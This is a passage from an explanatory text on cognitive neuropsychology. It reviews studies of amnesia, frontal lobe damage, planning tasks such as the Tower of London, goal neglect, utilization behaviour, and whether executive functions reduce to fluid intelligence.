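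The patients did as well as healthy people on all four tasks. They got 78% of the statements right, compared with 76% for the healthy group. But they did worse on later memory tests that used material from the other three tasks, scoring 60% to 69%, compared with 73% to 83% for healthy people. Squire concludes that people need the hippocampus to remember such material but not to form many kinds of spatial image. He allows that they may need it for more elaborate images, and turning a letter upright is much simpler than imagining a beach. The conflict with the findings of Hassabis and colleagues therefore rests on the results from 2010.

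The findings may conflict because the patients had different injuries. Squire points out that seven of the patients who could not construct scenes had limbic encephalitis, an inflammation that can cause damage well beyond the hippocampus. Most of his own patients had lost their memory after their brains were deprived of oxygen. If he is right, damage outside the hippocampus may cause some of the trouble with imagining.

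Mullally and Maguire think instead that the patients in the 2010 study were not impaired enough. They say these patients had only mild memory problems, with scores that did not differ significantly from the comparison group's. However, the amount of surviving tissue is hard to judge from scans. Squire's six later patients had lost between 33% and 49% of their hippocampal volume, similar to P01's loss. But when researchers examined the brains of two earlier patients after death, they found that similar shrinkage had accompanied the loss of nearly all the neurons in the hippocampus.

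Another explanation, proposed by Addis and Schacter, is that people imagine the future by recombining details from their past. On this account, a patient who has kept plenty of old memories can still use them to imagine the future. This might explain why some patients succeed, but it does not fit P01 well, because he had hardly any such memories.

Evidence from people whose hippocampi were damaged early in life is harder to interpret. Jon was born 14 weeks early and has lost about half the volume of both hippocampi. Maguire and colleagues gave him the test that P01 had taken, and his richness score of 42.8 was close to the healthy average. But he said he had to work at it, starting from one point and filling in the details, and that he rarely pictures scenes in daily life unless he has to. His normal score may therefore reflect a strategy he has practised for years. Studies disagree about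 whether H.C., who has the same condition, can imagine future events normally. *From memory to prospection* cites a study in which she had trouble generating both past and future events, while *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* reports the opposite in its title.

Severe damage to the hippocampus in adulthood seems to leave many people, though not all, able to imagine only sparse and fragmented scenes. Damage to other areas may be partly responsible. But describing a beach in detail is not planning, so these results don't show whether such patients can weigh up a possible future or work out how to reach it.

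### Waiting for a larger reward

Psychologists measure how much people value the future by offering them a choice between a sum of money soon and a larger sum later. In *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice*, Seinstra, Grzymek and Kalenscher (2015) offered older adults either €20 after a delay of up to a year or a smaller sum sooner. If someone finds €10 tomorrow as attractive as €20 in nine months, the delay has roughly halved the value of the €20. This loss of value is called delay discounting.

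Value usually falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. A common formula for this is *V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*), where *V* is what the reward is worth to the person now, *A* is the amount, *D* is the delay and *k* is the person's impatience. If *k* is 0.1 per month, €20 is worth about €15.40 with a delay of three months, €10.50 with a delay of nine months and €9.10 with a delay of a year. The first three months reduce its value by about €4.60 and the last three by only about €1.40.

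Kwan, Rosenbaum, the philosopher Carl Craver and others found that K.C. discounted later rewards at a rate within the normal range and made consistent choices, although he could not imagine what he would do with the money. If people had to picture a future in order to value it, he should have taken whatever money he could get at once. Seinstra and colleagues describe a similar pattern in people with hippocampal amnesia, who could not imagine future events in detail but whose decisions about the future were relatively intact.

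Picturing the future can still influence a choice. Addis and Schacter note that people wait longer for larger rewards when researchers encourage them to imagine specific future events. Seinstra and colleagues cite a later experiment in which people with amnesia discounted delayed rewards about as much as healthy people did. Prompting both groups to imagine spending the later reward made the healthy people more patient, but not the people with amnesia. It seems that a vivid picture can make a distant reward more attractive, but that people can value the reward without one.

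Other evidence suggests a closer link with memory. *Subjective Time in Dementia* reports that people with Alzheimer's disease or milder cognitive impairment discount later rewards more steeply when their memory and future thinking are worse. *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons* notes that rats with a malfunctioning hippocampus also discount more steeply. But Alzheimer's disease damages much more than the hippocampus. Rats also have to learn about the rewards during the experiment, whereas people can read the two offers. Seinstra and colleagues found no clear overall relationship between memory and discounting in 58 healthy older people. Men with better memories for their own lives were more patient, while women with better memories tended to be less patient.

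Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the area that E.V.R.'s tumour affected, has a clearer effect on these choices. *Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting* lists people with such damage, people with addictions and compulsive gamblers among the groups that discount later rewards especially steeply.

If these frontal patients could picture the future normally, that would complete a double dissociation, but the evidence is mixed. McCormick and colleagues cite one study in which people with ventromedial damage could describe a single moment from their past in as much detail as healthy people, while people with damage around the hippocampus could not. In another study, people with ventromedial damage had trouble describing how a whole event unfolded, and such patients have also done badly at imagining scenes. McCormick and colleagues suggest that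 hippocampal damage makes it hard to bring even one scene to mind, while ventromedial damage may make it hard to follow an event from one scene to the next. For now, the evidence that people can value a future without picturing it is stronger than the evidence that they can picture one without valuing it.

### Working out steps without lasting memory

People with amnesia can also work out how one event might lead to another. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) asked people with damage to both hippocampi to imagine how events might have turned out differently. The patients did about as well as healthy people. They could take an episode apart, add to it and change the order of events to find a plausible alternative, but they tended to avoid alternatives that required imagining a new spatial setting.

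Planning requires doing much the same thing with future events. The result also fits M.S.'s steady progress on the Tower of Hanoi within a single day. A plan for the coming month is harder for people with amnesia, because it depends on what they have already arranged and because they may not remember making it.

### The Tower of London

If working out steps does not depend on lasting memory, it may depend on the frontal lobes. Tim Shallice tested this in 1982 with the Tower of London puzzle, which he adapted from the Tower of Hanoi. It has three beads of different colours and three pegs of different heights, which have room for one, two and three beads. The player has to copy a target arrangement in as few moves as possible, moving one bead at a time. Because the beads are the same size, any bead can sit on any other, and the experimenter can make the problems gradually harder without changing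 the rules.

Suppose that red is on the tall peg with green on top of it, and blue is on the middle peg. The target has green on the tall peg, blue on the middle peg and red on the short peg. The player can solve this in three moves:

| Move | Tall peg (holds three) | Middle peg (holds two) | Short peg (holds one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Red, with green on top | Blue | Empty |
| 1. Green to the middle peg | Red | Blue, with green on top | Empty |
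| 2. Red to the short peg | Empty | Blue, with green on top | Red |
| 3. Green to the tall peg | Green | Blue | Red |

There is no shorter solution, because red has to move once and green has to move twice, first out of red's way and then back.

The problem is easy, but people who do not look ahead can still make a mistake. Green is already on the correct peg, so the first move seems to undo a correct placement. Red needs to go on the short peg, but that peg is empty and looks like the obvious place for green. A player who puts green there has to move red on top of blue, return green to the tall peg and then move red to the short peg, for a total of four moves. Harder problems need five moves or more, so the player has to look further ahead to find the correct first move.

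Shallice compared people with damage to the front or back of either half of the brain. Those with damage to the front of the left half solved the fewest problems at the first attempt. In 1990, Adrian Owen and colleagues gave a computer version of the puzzle to 26 people who had had part of one or both frontal lobes surgically removed, and to healthy people of similar age and IQ. The frontal patients needed more moves to reach the target.

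Owen and colleagues also measured how long people spent thinking. Because frontal patients moved their hands more slowly, the researchers had each person copy the same moves one at a time on the computer, and subtracted the time this took. The patients thought for a normal length of time before their first move, but longer than the healthy group after it.

The patients spent as long preparing as anyone else, so they probably did not do badly just because they rushed in. They seem to have made worse or less complete plans and then had to work out the rest as they went along. A poor short-term memory for positions does not readily explain the result, because they could repeat a sequence of positions on the screen about as well as healthy people. But the times do not show what a person was thinking about, and some patients may instead have made a good plan and failed to carry it out.

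The puzzle also relies on more than planning. Bocchi, Palmiero and colleagues (2020), in *Travel Planning Ability in Right Brain-Damaged Patients*, point out that players have to keep the target in mind, imagine the beads in new positions, put the moves in order and check the result. Damage to any of these abilities could lower the score. Shallice's and Owen's results show that frontal damage often makes people worse at the puzzle, but they don't show that the frontal lobes contain a single planning mechanism.

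### An architect without a design

The Tower of London also differs from most planning in daily life. The player has a starting point, a target and a short list of permitted moves, and anyone can see when the puzzle is finished. Someone planning a career or a building must first decide what would count as a good result. E.V.R. passed his clinical tests but still ruined his finances, which suggests that tests with one correct answer can miss a serious problem.

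In 2000, Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman examined this kind of planning in P.F., a 57-year-old architect with damage to the right prefrontal cortex. They asked him and a healthy architect of similar age and education to design a new layout for their laboratory. The brief was open-ended, as it would be for a real client, and both men had about two hours.

P.F. still knew a great deal about architecture and used this knowledge skilfully to explore what the brief required, but he could not turn his analysis into a design. He started sketching only about two-thirds of the way through the session, and then produced three separate fragments that he did not develop or combine. He made little use of his earlier analysis. The healthy architect moved from the brief to rough ideas and then to a detailed plan, a stage P.F. never reached.

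Goel and Grafman explain this by pointing to the early stage of design, when designers work with vague ideas that do not yet commit them to anything and move from one idea to another before choosing one to refine. They think the right prefrontal cortex supports this stage, and that P.F.'s injury damaged that region but spared his knowledge and his ability to analyse a problem.

P.F.'s behaviour also fits a simpler explanation. He may have been able to come up with designs but had difficulty switching between activities, and so could not stop analysing the brief and start drawing. Goel and Grafman compared one patient with one healthy architect on one brief, and architects differ a good deal in how they work. The case is good evidence that professional knowledge is not enough to produce a plan, but weaker evidence about what P.F. lacked.

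People with amnesia may find open-ended planning hard too. The person with amnesia who could think of hardly any uses for cardboard boxes would probably struggle to think of ways to lay out a laboratory. Open-ended planning may therefore depend on both the hippocampus and the frontal lobes, even if short puzzles depend much more on the frontal lobes.

### Planning moves and planning a route

Planning may not be one ability, even for problems with clear rules. Bocchi and colleagues tested two women, a 65-year-old teacher and a 51-year-old healthcare worker, about two months after each had a stroke in the right half of the brain. Neither had trouble with abstract reasoning, and neither ignored things on her left, as many people do after such a stroke.

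Both women did a 16-problem version of the Tower of London and a new test called the Minefield Task, in which the researchers placed felt "mines" on a chequered carpet of 64 squares, two and a half metres across. Each woman studied the mines for ten seconds, then put on a blindfold while the researchers removed the mines and marked a start and a finish. She then had to trace the shortest safe route with a pointer. The test began with two mines, and the number rose to nine if she kept succeeding.

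The teacher scored 24 out of 48 on the Tower of London, where ten healthy people averaged 36.5. But she avoided all nine mines on the Minefield Task, where the healthy people avoided an average of 5.1. The healthcare worker had the opposite pattern, scoring 46 on the Tower of London and 2 on the Minefield Task. The two women's scores form a double dissociation. Bocchi and colleagues estimate that fewer than one healthy person in a hundred would have a gap between the two scores as large as either woman's.

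They conclude that planning a route is a separate ability from planning how to rearrange objects. They also mention people who have had trouble finding their way all their lives, some of whom cannot plan a route but do well on the Tower of London. This is evidence for half of the dissociation from people who have not had a stroke.

However, the two tests also differ in that the target in the Tower of London stays in view, whereas the mines disappear before the person can plan a route around them. The healthcare worker may have forgotten where the mines were, in which case good planning would not have helped her. She did well on another test that required remembering a route across the floor, but that is different from remembering the positions of several obstacles. Bocchi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test memory for the mines separately. The teacher's Tower of London score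 was also only just below their normal range, and the comparison group had only ten people.

The location of the damage does not settle the question either. The paper says in one place that the teacher's stroke mainly affected the temporal and parietal lobes, and in another that it mainly affected the frontal lobe. Her low score on the Tower of London therefore cannot show whether someone with undamaged frontal lobes can fail the puzzle. The healthcare worker's damage was more clearly located, mostly towards the back of the brain, so a person can apparently fail to plan a route without injury to the prefrontal cortex.

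Bocchi and colleagues cite theories in which the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex plan routes together. In these theories, the hippocampus represents the layout of a place, the prefrontal cortex uses that layout to compare routes, and the two must exchange information again when a closed road forces a detour. A frontal patient might therefore plan a poor route by choosing badly among streets they know well, while a person with amnesia might do so because they lack a reliable map, even if they reason well. Jon, who can imagine a tropical beach in normal detail if he works at it, still has difficulty finding his way around.

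## Why do some people know the goal and still not act on it?

After surgery for a frontal tumour, the accountant E.V.R. could usually say what a sensible person ought to do, but his working life collapsed. During one assessment, an examiner described a psychiatrist who refused to treat a patient after learning that the patient had once resorted to cannibalism to survive. E.V.R. answered that a psychiatrist's duty is to treat mental illness, not to judge what patients have done. He also followed world events and could discuss complicated social and financial questions.

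He managed his own life much less sensibly. His wife left him, and he moved in with his parents, remarried and divorced again. Loring and Meador report that he compared brands and prices at length before buying anything small, and refused to part with dead houseplants, six broken fans and five broken television sets. He hoped to start a luxury travel business, driving wealthy people around the country in a motor home. He was thinking of marrying a woman and was trying to persuade her to back the business.

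Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio, who published E.V.R.'s case in 1985, thought that he still knew how to behave and could recall this knowledge when questioned, but that real situations did not bring it to mind. His life story is a poor test of this idea because it mixes several problems. When he kept arriving late for work, he may have been failing to act on a goal he accepted, but the motor home scheme looks more like a bad choice of goal. To isolate the failure to act, researchers need to give people simple, clear goals and see whether they keep to them.

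### Six simple tasks and a list of errands

Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, studied three patients whose head injuries had damaged the prefrontal cortex. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on a range of standard tests of frontal function. But as *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* explains, standard tests rarely require people to organise their own behaviour for more than a few minutes or to manage competing tasks, so Shallice and Burgess designed two tests that made these demands.

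In the Six Elements test, a person has 15 minutes to work on three kinds of simple task, with two sets of each. *The Behavioral and Cognitive Executive Disorders of Stroke* describes a version that uses picture naming, arithmetic and dictation. The person should attempt all six sets but must not do both sets of the same kind in a row. The examiner doesn't say when to switch, so the person has to stop one task and start another unprompted.

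The Multiple Errands test took place in a London shopping street. The patients had to buy a few items, such as a brown loaf, and find out some information, such as what they would need to know to send a postcard. They also had to follow rules, including one to spend as little money as possible. Shallice and Burgess counted four kinds of error:

- An *inefficiency* is a failure to use a better approach, such as walking past the baker's and having to come back.
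- A *rule break* is an action that the instructions forbid.
- An *interpretation failure* is a misunderstanding of what an errand requires.
- A *task failure* is an errand that the person leaves out or does not complete properly.

All three patients had severe difficulty with both tests. They typically spent too long on one task and neglected the others.

Forgetting the instructions does not explain this, because the patients had the rules on a card in front of them. Shallice and Burgess also ruled out poor motivation. The patients' typical error was working too long on part of the test, which supports this conclusion because someone who did not care about the test would be unlikely to do that.

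Their explanation is that the patients could form an intention but could not reactivate it after a delay when nothing around them reminded them of it. Someone doing the Six Elements test might decide to spend two minutes on arithmetic and then name some pictures. After two minutes, nothing on the page of sums signals that it is time to switch, so the person has to remember the pictures unprompted. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, by contrast, each new card prompts a response. This would explain how a patient can pass that test and still fail to complete a list of errands.

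This evidence comes from only three patients, one of whom also did badly on some of the standard frontal tests. A severe head injury can also damage many parts of the brain. Researchers could locate the damage well in only one of the three, A.P., who had lost tissue at the front tip of both frontal lobes.

Burgess (2000), in *Strategy application disorder*, acknowledges that clear cases are rare but argues that studies of larger groups confirm the pattern. He reports striking dissociations between tests like the Six Elements and two of the most common frontal tests, card sorting and verbal fluency (listing as many words of a given kind as possible). A normal score on card sorting or verbal fluency is therefore weak evidence that someone can manage a list of errands.

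### Does the clinic hide the problem?

In 1986, the neurologist Marsel Mesulam offered another explanation for why such patients do well in a clinic and badly at home. He suggested that the clinic itself might provide enough structure to suppress the problem, since the examiner sets the task, clears the desk and says when to start. If so, any test in a clinic may miss the problem.

Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (2009) think the main problem is the choice of tests. Standard assessments don't measure several abilities that depend on the front tip of the frontal lobes, including multitasking and carrying out an intention later. They argue that clinicians could measure these abilities in an office with suitable tests. The Six Elements test supports this view, since people do it at a desk.

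However, a desk test may be less sensitive than a trip to the shops. In *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Daniel Tranel's group gave close adaptations of both tests to nine people with damage in the region that E.V.R.'s tumour had affected, eight with damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex, 17 with brain damage outside it, and 20 healthy people. The three patient groups did about equally well on card sorting.

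On the Six Elements test, the ventromedial patients attempted an average of 3.7 of the six tasks and the healthy people attempted 4.9, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size. In a shopping mall, the same patients attempted and completed fewer errands than the healthy people. They also made more errors than both the healthy people and the people whose damage was outside the prefrontal cortex.

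With only nine patients, the Six Elements test could easily have missed a real deficit, so the study does not show that the problem disappears in desk-based tests. It also gives little reason to think that the ventromedial region matters more for errands than the rest of the prefrontal cortex, because the nine patients differed most clearly from healthy people and from patients without prefrontal damage. It does suggest that longer, more open-ended tests reveal more, but Tranel's group found the errands so laborious to administer that they doubted whether the extra information would justify routine use.

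### Remembering at the right moment

Prospective memory is the ability to carry out an intended action after a delay. It involves more than storing information. Someone who promises to phone a friend at five has to remember the promise and also think of it at five.

Burgess and others gave 60 patients the Greenwich test, in which people alternate between three tasks for ten minutes. Patients with damage near the front tip of the frontal lobes could learn the rules, form a plan, remember what they had done and say what they should have done. But they "did not do what they intended to do".

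If Shallice and Burgess are right about delayed intentions, such patients should do better when something in view signals the intention. Volle, Gonen-Yaacovi and colleagues (2011), in *The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory*, tested this in 107 healthy people and 45 people with damage in various parts of the brain, eight of whom had damage at the front tip.

Each person saw two words at a time, such as "nut" and "rucksack", and pressed a key to show which was shorter. After some practice, they received an extra instruction. In one version, they had to press the space bar whenever either word was an animal, which happened 15 times in about 250 trials. In the other, they had to press it every 30 seconds. They could check a stopwatch, but only by pressing a button to open its box. The researchers ran both versions with pictures as well as words.

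Damage at the tip of the right frontal lobe was associated with poor performance when time was the only cue. The eight patients with this damage pressed the space bar about every 48 seconds on average, compared with about every 32 seconds for the other patients. They had no such deficit when the cue was an animal. Performance on separate tests of attention, self-restraint and following several instructions did not explain the difference.

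The delayed-intention theory predicts this, since an animal on the screen can remind people of what they meant to do, while the passing of 30 seconds cannot. But these patients were also poor at estimating time, so they may have remembered the instruction and thought that less time had passed. They could have corrected for this by opening the stopwatch box more often, but only if they had thought to. Volle and colleagues leave both explanations open. To separate them, researchers would need to test a delayed intention that has no obvious cue and does not depend on judging time.

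### Poor strategy or broken rules?

In *Disorders in planning and strategy application in frontal lobe lesion patients*, Gouveia, Brucki and colleagues (2007) used a modified Six Elements test to examine whether frontal patients do badly on such tests because they never work out a good strategy. Patients with damage to the left frontal lobe did badly, mainly because they were more likely to break the rules. The researchers conclude that these patients had trouble following a plan rather than devising one.

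Their left frontal patients, unlike the best of Shallice and Burgess's cases, also did badly on verbal fluency and on the Trail Making Test, in which people join scattered numbers and letters in order. These patients' rule-breaking may therefore have been part of a broader deficit.

*Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* also found rule-breaking in a much shorter task, in which people drew as many different designs as they could under a few restrictions. Frontal patients attempted about as many designs as healthy people, but those with damage on the right broke the rules an average of 1.9 times, compared with 1.1 for those with damage on the left and 0.3 for healthy people. Only the right frontal group differed reliably from the healthy group, and the two patient groups did not differ reliably from each other. Together with Gouveia's result, this leaves it unclear whether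 one side of the brain matters more.

Researchers can learn more about why people break rules by asking them to state the rules after they finish the task. A patient who broke a rule may have misunderstood it, forgotten it, or known it throughout, and counting broken rules cannot distinguish these cases.

### Goal neglect

Clinicians had long known of patients with frontal lobe damage who could repeat an instruction but did not follow it. In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) named this goal neglect, the failure to act on a requirement that one has understood and can still state. They write that the requirement seems to slip the person's mind. They found neglect to be extremely common after frontal damage, but some healthy people showed it too, especially those with low fluid intelligence.

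In these experiments, people neglected goals when the task was new, when they got little feedback about their mistakes, and when they had to meet several requirements at once. The Multiple Errands test has all these features. Cooking a familiar meal has fewer of them, which might be one reason people who neglect goals can seem competent in their usual routines.

Some people in the 1996 experiments did an entire task wrongly and then recalled its rules correctly. A later experiment by John Duncan and others, published in 2008, shows how this can happen. Bhandari and Duncan (2014), in *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour*, describe the procedure. Two digits appeared side by side on a screen, usually with a coloured shape around each, and the correct response depended on the shapes:

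| What appeared on the screen | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The shapes differed in both colour and form | Do nothing |
| The shapes matched in colour or form, but not both | Press the key on the side of the larger digit |
| The shapes matched in both colour and form | Do nothing |
| The digits had no shapes around them | Add the digits and say the total |

One group learned and practised all four rules. The experimenters then told this group that digits without shapes would not appear in the main part of the experiment, and none did. The other group never heard about the fourth rule, so both groups did the same task.

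Many people simplified the task. For example, some pressed a key when the shapes matched in both colour and form, as if they had matched in only one, and kept doing so throughout. When the experimenters asked for the rules afterwards, people often correctly stated the rule they had been ignoring. This neglect was much more common in the group that had learned a fourth rule, even though they knew they would not need it.

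The extra rule made the instructions more complicated without making any trial harder, so the demands of responding cannot explain the difference between the groups. Duncan and others suggested that people use instructions to build a mental model of the task. The model has limited room, so as it fills up, some requirements are represented only weakly and people fail to act on them.

Bhandari and Duncan then found that the total number of rules did not matter. They gave 32 healthy adults, aged 40 to 67, tasks with two separate parts. In one part, people saw a picture of a motorbike with two boxes beneath it and had to touch the box that contained a lower-case letter. On a quarter of trials, a dot beneath that box meant they should touch the dot instead. This was the rule people were most likely to neglect. In the more complicated version, they first had to follow other rules to work out which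 of four panels to use.

These extra rules increased neglect of other rules in the same part of the task, but not in the other part. Neglect developed over the first few trials and then stayed fairly stable. Bhandari and Duncan conclude that people neglect rules because, when they first turn instructions into behaviour, they cannot pick out the ones that matter for the current decision. A long list of instructions may therefore cause little neglect if it divides into parts that people can think about separately.

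The recall test shows that the rule was still in memory at the end of the experiment, but not that the person had it in mind on each trial. The experimenter's question may act as a reminder. Still, someone who can answer the question has not lost the information, which distinguishes goal neglect from the forgetting seen in amnesia.

Goal neglect in this task also differs from the problem that Shallice and Burgess described. Matching shapes were on the screen each time the neglected rule applied, so people did not have to remember an intention without a cue. The patients in the London street had to think of the next errand while they were busy with something else. Both groups failed to do what they knew they should, but a person might have one problem without the other. This seems to happen in Volle's patients, who responded normally to animals but too late when only the time could prompt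 them.

### When objects take over

Some frontal patients act readily, but on whatever is in front of them. In utilization behaviour, an object in view or within reach triggers the action that normally goes with it, whether or not the person has a reason to do it. When an examiner put a toothbrush and toothpaste in front of one 72-year-old man without giving him any instructions, he brushed his teeth. When asked why, he could say only that he had wanted to use them. Some patients also copy an examiner's gestures, such as clapping or saluting, without being asked.

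The neurologist François Lhermitte took two such patients, a 51-year-old engineer and a 52-year-old woman who had done domestic work, into everyday settings. Both had had surgery for tumours in the left frontal lobe. At a buffet with about 20 people, the engineer helped himself to food and orange juice, while the woman arranged glasses and offered to serve Lhermitte. At a table with make-up and handguns, she put on the make-up and he examined the guns. When Lhermitte quietly said "museum" in an apartment, the engineer began to study the paintings on the wall.

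The surroundings prompted these actions, but each patient's habits and past work influenced what they did. Both patients believed they had acted naturally and by choice.

Shallice objected that Lhermitte's patients may have thought he wanted them to use the objects, since he sometimes put things into their hands. Patients who copied gestures did say they thought the examiner meant them to. Shallice and others therefore left objects within a patient's reach during an unrelated examination, and the patient still used them. A misunderstanding may account for some of Lhermitte's observations, but probably not all.

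Shallice and the psychologist Donald Norman proposed a theory that would explain utilization behaviour. In their theory, familiar sights set off well-learned routines, and a supervisory system in the prefrontal cortex intervenes when a situation is new or when routines conflict. If an injury weakens the supervisory system, seeing a toothbrush may be enough to start the routine for brushing teeth. The theory can also explain why a patient keeps doing sums when it is time to move on. Its breadth is also a weakness, because it fits both patients who cannot leave a task and patients whom any object can distract. Predicting which problem a given patient will have would require a more detailed account of the supervisory system's parts.

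According to Loring and Meador, patients who show utilization behaviour also tend to have impaired memory and intelligence and to do badly on card sorting. These patients are therefore weaker evidence for a separable component than E.V.R. or the two better-preserved patients of Shallice and Burgess.

### When nothing starts

The apathetic patients with damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes have almost the opposite problem, a loss of initiative. In severe cases they may eat only when someone feeds them. Yet those who can cooperate with an examiner may do adequately on many tests, although they have trouble holding back a response when the test requires it. Their inactivity at home can therefore hide abilities they still have.

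Loss of initiative doesn't always affect every activity equally. In *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage*, Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues describe P.G., a woman with massive damage to both frontal lobes after a herpes infection of the brain. She was sometimes apathetic and sometimes impulsive. The only activities they saw her start on her own were eating, for which she had an unusually strong urge, and playing games. A strong enough desire could apparently still get her to act. But the infection had also damaged parts of her temporal lobes, so her behaviour cannot show what frontal damage does by itself.

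### Telling the failures apart

A burnt roast could result from any of these problems, or from forgetting the meat. P.G.'s mixture of apathy and impulsiveness shows that one person can have more than one of them, so an observer may need to watch for some time. The most useful observations are what the person says when asked about the goal and what happens when the surroundings change.

| Failure | What the person does | Observation that tells it apart |
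|---|---|---|
| Forgetting the goal | Drops the goal and does not return to it | Cannot say what the goal was when asked |
| Neglecting the goal | Leaves out a requirement, or stays too long on one part of the task | Can state the requirement correctly, even just after failing to meet it |
| Being captured by the surroundings | Uses whatever is in view, or copies other people's gestures | Does different things when the objects or people nearby change |
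| Not starting | Sits still and says little | Begins almost nothing whatever is in view, but may do adequately on a test that an examiner sets |

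## Are these several abilities or one general one?

Frontal patients may plan badly, stick to an outdated rule or neglect a goal they can still state. These problems seem separate but could share a cause, and psychologists have long argued over whether executive functions are one ability or several. John Duncan, whose experiments linked goal neglect to fluid intelligence, thinks a loss of this general problem-solving ability accounts for much of the impairment in frontal patients.

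### The case for one ability

*Binet's Error* describes the old puzzle that Duncan starts from. Many people have considered the frontal cortex the seat of human intelligence, yet frontal damage often leaves IQ unaffected. Duncan answers that IQ tests measure two kinds of intelligence. Frontal damage does little to crystallised intelligence, which is knowledge built up over years, such as vocabulary, but it can considerably reduce fluid intelligence.

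In 1995 Duncan and others compared patients' scores on a standard IQ test with their scores on the Culture Fair, a set of timed puzzles made of geometrical figures. Three frontal patients did much worse on the puzzles than on the IQ test, while five patients with damage elsewhere did not. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, consider this sample too small to generalise from.

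The idea of a general ability dates from the early twentieth century, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a common factor, *g*, contributes to all of them. Fluid intelligence tests are the best measure of *g*. If *g* also contributes to every executive test, then a low score on one of them may reflect a general loss rather than a specific problem with planning or switching.

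Duncan used brain scans to look for the source of this ability. When healthy people do harder versions of different tasks, such as those testing perception, memory or self-restraint, much the same patches of cortex become more active. These patches, which Duncan calls the multiple-demand network, lie on the outer and inner surfaces of the frontal lobes, in a fold beneath the outer surface, and along a groove in the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain. In *The multiple-demand (MD) system of the primate brain* (2010), Duncan proposes that people reach a goal by assembling a series of smaller tasks, and that this network defines each one and reorganises quickly for the next. If the network is damaged, a person might fail to act on whichever rule matters at that moment, as people do in goal neglect.

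A brain area can be active on a scan without being needed for the task, so Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, studied 80 patients with damage to different parts of the cortex. Nobody had measured the patients' fluid intelligence before their injuries, so the researchers estimated it from age and a reading test, using a formula based on 33 healthy people. A patient's loss was the gap between this estimate and the current score. Damage to each region of the network predicted a loss, but damage outside it did not.

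Some of these regions lie beside regions that process language, so Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the same 80 patients in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*. Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence, while damage to the language regions predicted no such loss. The pattern was reversed for verbal fluency. However, the correlation between network damage and lost fluid intelligence was only 0.30, so the damage accounted for about 9% of the variation in that loss. Errors in estimating patients' abilities before their injuries may have weakened the correlation, but other kinds of damage probably matter too.

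### Comparing people with the same fluid intelligence

If lost fluid intelligence explains a frontal deficit, frontal patients should do as well as healthy people whose fluid intelligence is equally low. Roca, Parr and colleagues (2010) tested this on 44 frontal patients and 33 healthy people in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*. The patients did worse at card sorting and verbal fluency, but neither deficit remained once the researchers accounted for fluid intelligence.

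The researchers then gave more tests to 21 of the patients and to 25 other healthy people. One was the Hotel task, which is similar to the Six Elements test but more realistic. *Intelligence and executive functions in frontotemporal dementia* (Roca, Manes and colleagues, 2013) describes a version in which a person has 15 minutes to try five jobs, such as compiling bills, sorting coins and proofreading. There is no time to finish them, and the aim is to do some of each. The person can check the time only by uncovering a clock, and must also remember to press a button to open the hotel's garage doors at six minutes and to close them at twelve.

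The ideal is three minutes on each job, and the score is the sum of the deviations from it. Someone who spent all 15 minutes on the bills would be 12 minutes over on that job and three minutes short on each of the other four, for a total of 24 minutes.

The frontal patients still did worse on this task after the correction for fluid intelligence. The same was true of a proverbs test and a social test called Faux Pas, in which people must notice when a character in a story unintentionally says something hurtful. The patients who did badly on these tests tended to have damage near the front of the right frontal lobe.

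The invented scores below show how the correction works. Higher scores are better on both tests.

| Fluid IQ | Card sorting, healthy person | Card sorting, patient | Hotel task, healthy person | Hotel task, patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | – | 40 | – | 46 |
| 90 | 50 | 50 | 68 | 48 |
| 100 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| 110 | 70 | 70 | 72 | 52 |
| 120 | 80 | – | 74 | – |
| Group average | 65 | 55 | 71 | 49 |

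In a simplified example, the patients average 10 points below healthy people at card sorting and 22 points below them on the Hotel task. Each patient sorts cards as well as a healthy person with the same IQ, so the patients' lower IQs explain the whole card-sorting gap. On the Hotel task, each patient scores 20 points below a healthy person with the same IQ, so lower IQs explain only two of the 22 points. Real scores are more scattered and few people have an exact match, so researchers usually fit a line relating score to IQ for each group, with the same slope for both, and measure the distance between the lines.

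Later studies of other illnesses have found broadly similar results. Roca, Manes and colleagues studied 35 people with a form of dementia that attacks the frontal lobes. Correcting for general ability removed their deficits in card sorting, verbal fluency and the Trail Making Test, but not in the Hotel task or Faux Pas. On the Hotel task, only the 19 more impaired patients still differed reliably from healthy people. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis* reports that patients' difficulty with understanding other people's thoughts and feelings also remained after the correction, but that these patients had no deficit in multitasking.

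Correcting for fluid intelligence removed the deficit on the Iowa Gambling Task in the 2010 frontal patients, few of whom had ventromedial damage, but not in the people with dementia, whose disease damages that area early. The 2013 paper suggests that people can do badly on the task for more than one reason, so whether fluid intelligence explains a deficit may depend on the patient as well as the test.

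### What matching cannot prove

A deficit that disappears after matching is consistent with one general ability but does not establish it. The puzzles that measure fluid intelligence may require several executive abilities. Suppose a person's puzzle score is the sum of two abilities, switching and planning, and healthy people who score 100 typically have 50 points of each. A patient who started with 60 of each loses 20 points of switching, and so scores 40 + 60 = 100. Compared with healthy people with the same total, this patient is 10 points worse at switching and 10 points better at planning.

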